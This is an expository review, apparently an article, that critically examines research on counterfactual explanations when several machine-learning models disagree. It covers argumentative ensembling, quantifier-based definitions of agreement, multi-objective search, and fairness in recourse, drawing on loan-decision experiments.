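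Jiang and colleagues prove that, in this construction, the stable sets are the same as the d-preferred sets, and the c-preferred sets are the same as the s-preferred ones. This leaves two distinct rules, a looser one that doesn't require safety and a stricter one that does. The looser rule guarantees only model agreement and counterfactual validity.

The looser rule can fail when two equally ranked models disagree. If M₁ rejects an applicant, M₂ accepts, and both counterfactuals, c₁ and c₂, are valid for both models, then the only direct attacks are between M₁ and M₂. Under the looser rule, {M₁, c₁}, {M₂, c₂} and {c₁, c₂} are all acceptable and equally large. The method could therefore return two counterfactuals and no model, leaving no decision for them to explain. The stricter rule excludes {c₁, c₂} because c₁ counts as attacking M₂, which c₂ supports.

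In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues avoided this outcome by choosing, among equally large sets, one with at least one model and one counterfactual, if one existed. With that fix, the looser rule always returned both, and it satisfied coherence for more than 95% of test inputs. The stricter rule still guarantees everything the looser one does.

### When explanations overturn a vote

Argumentative ensembling can overturn a majority for two reasons. First, it measures each side by its largest compatible group, so a majority whose models reject each other's counterfactuals can lose to a smaller side with a larger compatible group. Second, the user's ranking of the models can override how many are on each side. Jiang and colleagues prove that a model ranked strictly above all others belongs to every acceptable set. If the user ranks by accuracy and no two models tie, the ensemble therefore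 always gives the same decision as the most accurate model, however many others disagree.

The 2024 experiments measured how often the method agreed with the majority. Without a ranking, it did so for between 94.3% and 99.4% of test inputs, depending on the data set and the number of models. With a ranking by accuracy, agreement fell as low as 82.5%. Every model in these experiments had a different accuracy, so one model effectively made each decision. The figures for the unranked method are somewhat high because the experiments broke ties in favour of the majority instead of at random. They also include inputs on which all the models agreed, so the method must have overturned the majority in a larger share of the cases where the models disagreed.

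An applicant's outcome can depend on how well the models' explanations fit together, which may have little to do with whether the applicant will repay a loan. The method also treats acceptance and rejection alike. If the two are swapped in the five-model example, the method rejects an applicant whom three of the five models accept. It does so partly because those three models differ on which changes would lead to rejection, which is information the applicant has no use for.

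The outcome also depends on how the bank generates its counterfactuals. Jiang and colleagues prove that all three methods make the same selection if the models rank equally and every counterfactual is valid for every model on its own side. In that case, the methods always select the majority. A bank could therefore change who gets a loan without changing any model, by replacing counterfactuals right at one model's boundary with more robust ones. The experiments used only one generation method, and the 2025 extension leaves the effect of other kinds of counterfactual to future work.

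Jiang and colleagues choose the prediction and the recourse "in tandem" because a counterfactual carries information about where a model's boundary lies near the applicant. Models whose counterfactuals are valid for one another probably have similar boundaries there, whereas models that only make the same prediction may do so for different reasons. Since a majority vote doesn't account for this difference, there is a reason to prefer a group of models that also agree on counterfactuals, but this doesn't show that such a group is more likely to be right. In the experiments, unranked selections were sometimes slightly more accurate than the majority vote and sometimes less.

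*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* warns that a counterfactual computed only after a vote may be hard to justify, and proposes reasoning about groups of models beforehand. But its definitions concern which counterfactuals to offer, not which decision to make, so they don't support overturning a vote. In Noorani and colleagues' work, explanations don't affect the decision either, because the search takes the ensemble as fixed.

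A bank that keeps using majority voting could also treat the vote as a single model and look for a change that reverses its decision. Models that already accept the applicant would count towards the new majority if they still accept after the change, so not every rejecting model would have to switch. Such a counterfactual shows the applicant what change would get them accepted, but only a bare majority of models may accept them after it.

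Jiang and colleagues say their method gives up majority vote to guarantee other properties, but those properties don't require giving it up. The bank could take the vote first and then apply argumentative ensembling only to the winning models. The top-ranked winner could always defend itself, so the selection would never be empty. This variant would satisfy every property except non-triviality, which the original method does not always satisfy either. In the five-model example with equal ranks, it would select M₁ and M₃ with c₁ and c₃, which neither baseline selects. With the example's ranking, it would select only M₂ and c₂, because M₂ outranks the other two. The published experiments do not include this variant, so we can't tell from them what is gained by letting explanations overturn the vote.

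## What does it cost to make an explanation hold for more models?

Making a counterfactual valid for more models can require a larger change to the input. Argumentative ensembling instead reaches agreement by dropping models. In 2024, Jiang and colleagues measured how many models it drops and how this affects accuracy.

They used three data sets: HELOC, COMPAS and German Credit. For each, they trained 150 neural networks on 80% of the data, varying the random seed, the training split and the layer sizes. They then drew sets of 10, 20 or 30 networks at random, five times for each size, and tested them on up to 500 people from the remaining 20%. A nearest-neighbour method, which starts from similar cases with the opposite decision, supplied one counterfactual per network. Without a ranking of the models, the results were:

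| Data set | Models in set | Models in the majority | Augmented: average validity | Robust: no counterfactual | Argumentative: models kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 10 | 94.3% | 65.7% | 34% | 49.9% |
| HELOC | 30 | 94.0% | 62.0% | 41% | 45.6% |
| COMPAS | 10 | 98.0% | 57.2% | 51% | 36.9% |
| COMPAS | 30 | 97.6% | 53.0% | 56% | 30.8% |
| German Credit | 10 | 81.7% | 75.7% | 44% | 58.0% |
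| German Credit | 30 | 80.7% | 72.7% | 70% | 55.1% |

Augmented ensembling returns all the majority's counterfactuals, and on average each is valid for only 53.0% to 75.7% of the majority's models. The share falls slightly as the sets grow, probably only because the average includes the model each counterfactual came from, for which it is always valid. Without that model, the share is about 61% on HELOC, 52% on COMPAS and 72% on German Credit, whatever the size of the set. So a counterfactual from one model is about as likely to be valid for another model in a large set as in a small one, but it must be valid for more models.

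Robust ensembling requires a counterfactual to be valid for every model in the majority, and it returned none for 34% to 70% of people. Suitable counterfactuals may still have existed for them, because robust ensembling only checks the counterfactuals it is given. The 2023 search might have found one.

Argumentative ensembling always returned at least one counterfactual, valid for every model it selected. But this 100% validity covers far fewer models than the percentages for augmented ensembling. With 30 models on COMPAS, argumentative ensembling selected about nine, while the average counterfactual from augmented ensembling was valid for about 16 of the 29 in the majority. For every data set and number of models, the average augmented counterfactual was valid for more models than argumentative ensembling selected. The selected counterfactuals may also be valid for some of the discarded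 models, which matters to an applicant whose next application goes to the full set of models, but the reported results don't show whether they are.

The experiments also don't report how far the counterfactuals are from the original inputs, so they can't show whether the applicant has to do more under one method than another.

The advice also remains somewhat arbitrary. With ten models on COMPAS, two or more selections tied for largest for 25.6% of people. The tied selections nearly always gave the same decision, but the advice could depend on which one the method chose. With 30 models, the share of people with ties fell to 13.3%. Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting all the tied selections instead of choosing one.

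### Properties and running time

In the 2025 extension, Jiang and colleagues counted how often each method satisfied each property. This is a harsher test of augmented ensembling, which almost never achieved counterfactual validity, because one invalid pairing of a counterfactual and a model is enough to fail. Argumentative ensembling usually selected more than one model, and did so more often with larger sets. It was most likely to select only one when it ranked models by accuracy, because it must then include the most accurate model, whose counterfactual may be valid for few of the others.

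The extension also reports times for the method with 50, 75 and 100 models. Below 30 models, finding the acceptable sets took almost no time. Above that, the time depended increasingly on how many conflicts the data set produced, and the stricter rule for acceptable sets was faster than the looser one because it leaves fewer sets to consider. These times exclude finding the conflicts, which requires testing every counterfactual on every model, or 10,000 tests per applicant with 100 models.

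Jiang and colleagues' approach needs a valid counterfactual from every model. They also acknowledge that their six properties are all-or-nothing, and suggest adding measures that vary by degree. Both papers leave to future work the question of how multiplicity affects users' evaluations of counterfactuals.

### Does accuracy suffer?

Jiang and colleagues conclude in both papers that their method does not compromise accuracy. This fits the results for HELOC and COMPAS, but not those for German Credit. In the 2024 paper, with 30 models, accuracy on German Credit was 71.0% for the majority vote and 68.3% for unranked argumentative ensembling. The 2025 figures are almost identical, at 70.9% and 68.2%.

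The published figures also show how often argumentative ensembling was right when it overturned the majority. With only two decisions to choose from, one method must be right whenever they disagree. On German Credit with 30 models, they disagreed on 5.7% of people, and argumentative ensembling was 2.7 percentage points less accurate, so the majority must have been right for 4.2% of people and argumentative ensembling for 1.5%.

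| Data set, 30 models | Majority vote accuracy | Argumentative accuracy | Decisions overturned | Overturned correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 71.8% | 71.6% | 1.8% | 44% |
| COMPAS | 85.9% | 86.2% | 1.0% | 65% |
| German Credit | 71.0% | 68.3% | 5.7% | 26% |

On HELOC and COMPAS, the method overturned too few decisions to change the accuracy much, whether or not the reversals were right. It overturned more than 2% of decisions only on German Credit, where about three-quarters of the reversals were wrong. That proportion was similar with 20 models, but with ten, almost half the reversals were right.

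The German Credit result is uncertain. The test set has only 200 people, so 5.7% is about 11 people per set of models, and all five sets were tested on the same people. The networks were also poor, averaging 66.3% accuracy. Approving everyone would be about 70% accurate, because German Credit labels 70% of applicants as good risks. The experiments therefore provide some evidence that overturning the majority reduces accuracy, but no evidence that overturning it often is safe.

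Ranking the models by accuracy raises the score on German Credit to 71.1%, which seems to remove the loss. Some of that gain is luck, though, and would probably disappear with new applicants, because Jiang and colleagues ranked the models on the same test inputs they used to score the ensemble. Since the ensemble follows its top-ranked model, its score is the highest that any model in the set achieved on those inputs. A fair test would rank the models on one group of people and score the ensemble on another.

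### Four kinds of agreement

*Counterfactual Explanations Under Model Multiplicity and Their Use in Computational Argumentation* defines weaker and stronger kinds of counterfactual. The definitions use the logical symbols ∀ ("for all") and ∃ ("there exists"), and all require the counterfactual to be within a set distance of the input:

- **∀∀**: all the models agree on the input, and all of them change their decision.
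- **∀∃**: all the models agree on the input, and at least one changes its decision.
- **∃∀**: some group of models agree on the input, and everyone in the group changes its decision.
- **∃∃**: some group of models agree on the input, and at least one in the group changes its decision.

In the loan example from the first section, three models reject an applicant who wants at least £10,000 over ten years or less.

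| Change | Models that now accept | Features changed | Kinds satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrow less than £10,000 | First only | 1 | ∀∃, ∃∀, ∃∃ |
| Extend the term beyond ten years | All three | 1 | All four |
| Both | All three | 2 | All four |

The last two kinds are equivalent because a group can consist of a single model. If one model changes its decision, it forms a group in which every member does. When all the models agree on the input, ∀∃ is equivalent to them too. The four definitions then reduce to two requirements, changing every model's decision or changing at least one.

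Alfano and colleagues classify the 2023 search as ∀∀ and describe the 2024 method, argumentative ensembling, as "in the spirit of" ∃∀. The second comparison is loose, because an ordinary counterfactual for one model already satisfies ∃∀, while argumentative ensembling looks for a large group of models in which each model's counterfactual is valid for the others.

### Counting the models

To distinguish degrees of agreement, Alfano and colleagues also count the groups of models that agree on the input and all change their decision under the counterfactual. A counterfactual has strength k if this count is at least k. If m models change their decision and all of them agreed on the input, every subset of those models, including the empty one, is such a group, so the count is 2ᵐ. Borrowing less changes one model's decision, so its count is 2, while extending the term changes three, so its count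 is 8.

The count of 2 includes the empty group of models. This makes k = 1 trivial, because every point within the distance limit has a count of at least 1, even if it changes no decision. The closest such point is the original input, so the best "counterfactual" of strength 1 is to change nothing. Alfano and colleagues nevertheless state that k = 1 is equivalent to ∃∃, which requires at least one changed decision. With their way of counting, ∃∃ is equivalent to k = 2. Leaving out the empty group would make k = 1 equivalent to ∃∃, but the highest possible count for n models would then be 2ⁿ − 1, so k = 2ⁿ would no longer be equivalent to ∀∀.

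A more serious problem arises when the models disagree about the applicant. Suppose two models reject and one accepts. A change after which all three accept has a count of 4. A change that reverses all three decisions, so that the third model now rejects, has a count of 5, because the third model forms an additional group by itself. The second change is worse for the applicant but scores higher, because the definition counts any change of decision, in either direction. For recourse, it would make more sense to count how many models accept the applicant after the change.

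### Paying for a third verdict

An invented medical example shows how the definitions can present a trade-off. Three clinicians use the same past cases to assess a new patient but prioritize different features, such as weight loss or a chronic condition. Each clinician's model predicts that the patient is in poor health. The clinicians suspect that the patient is healthy and ask which past cases they would have to disregard for the models to predict this.

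| Past cases removed | Models that change their prediction |
|---|---|
| C5 | First and third |
| C2 | Second and third |
| C3 and C5 | All three |
| C2 and C5 | All three |
| C5 and C6 | First only |

Removing one case can change two predictions, and changing the third requires removing one more. Alfano and colleagues argue that users should be able to choose between the smaller change and the wider agreement. But a larger change doesn't always bring wider agreement. Removing both C5 and C6 changes fewer predictions than removing C5 alone. The example changes the evidence behind the models and nothing about the patient, so it isn't recourse.

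Alfano and colleagues also study how hard such counterfactuals are to find. For the four kinds defined by ∀ and ∃, an algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether one exists, so the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For strengths between the two extremes, they show only that the problem is in NP, which means a proposed answer is quick to check. Checking that an answer is also the closest possible is in coNP, which means a counterexample is quick to check.

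From this they conclude that finer distinctions make the problem more complex. However, they prove only upper limits on the difficulty, and don't show that the intermediate strengths are hard. The results also apply only to one narrow setting, in which each model is an argumentation framework and accepts a set of arguments if they all belong to its *grounded extension*. This set starts with the arguments that nothing attacks and grows by repeatedly adding those it defends. The results therefore don't conflict with the 2023 proof that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks.

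### Trading one model's prediction against another's

In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization*, Keita Kinjo treats each model's prediction as a separate goal and looks for the *Pareto front*, the set of points where no model's prediction can improve without another's getting worse. The user then chooses a point from the front. An evolutionary algorithm finds the points by repeatedly combining and altering candidates, so the method needs only the models' outputs and works for any type of model. It can also handle numerical predictions, which the 2023 and 2024 methods can't. Unlike the 2023 search, it cannot prove that it has found the best points.

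A Pareto front can include points that make a model's prediction worse than it was for the original input, although Kinjo states that, by definition, no model's prediction gets worse. The point that most improves one model's prediction is normally on the front, even if it worsens another's. To be sure of an improvement for every model, the user would have to discard points that worsen any prediction or add a constraint that excludes them.

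In two simulations where the true outcome was known, Kinjo measured how often a counterfactual improved it. In the first, the rate was at least 99.9% whether two, three or four models had to agree. In the second, it was 88.0% with two models, 96.0% with three and 79.2% with four. The fourth model was a linear regression with more than twice the error of the others, so requiring agreement with an inaccurate model can make advice worse.

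Kinjo concludes that optimising across several models is "strictly necessary" for robustness, but counterfactuals for a single neural network improved the true outcome every time in both simulations. Kinjo doesn't report whether those counterfactuals also improved the other models' predictions, which would be a more direct test.

The method made larger changes than some single-model searches. In an experiment on web searches for sake, the average distance was 4.8 with three models, against 2.7 for the single-model method with the shortest average distance. Kinjo attributes the difference to having to satisfy several models. But the single-model searches penalised distance, while the multi-model search only kept it within a limit of 5 and didn't favour smaller changes. In the first simulation, adding models reduced the distance slightly, from 2.92 with two to 2.84 with four. These figures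 therefore don't show how much more an applicant must change to satisfy another model.

### Who should pay?

Jabbari provides better evidence on this by measuring success within fixed limits on change. Larger limits generally helped, while requiring acceptance by more diverse models could sharply reduce success. The extra computation is less of an obstacle. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the gap between the result for n models after T rounds and the best possible result is at most:

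gap ≤ 2√(ln n / T) + average error of the search in each round

The number of rounds only has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of models to keep the first term constant. Going from 12 models to 144 doubles the number of rounds, but each round must also evaluate 12 times as many models. The second term is unknown for neural networks.

All these methods require the applicant to make whatever change satisfies the models. Ganesh and colleagues argue that this is unfair when a bank replaces its model. They prove that advice more likely to stay valid after the replacement must direct applicants to regions where favourable cases strongly outnumber unfavourable ones. Such regions tend to reflect how the majority behaves, so robust advice gives people fewer options and widens disparities between groups. Their experiments on 39 data sets support this.

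They propose that the bank share the burden by considering its earlier advice when it chooses among equally good replacement models. Suppose 60% of the possible replacements would accept an applicant who has followed the advice, so one chosen at random has a 60% chance of accepting. If the bank draws three at random and can use any that accepts, the chance rises to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, and the applicant doesn't have to do anything more. The gain would be smaller with many applicants, because the bank has to choose one model for all of them.
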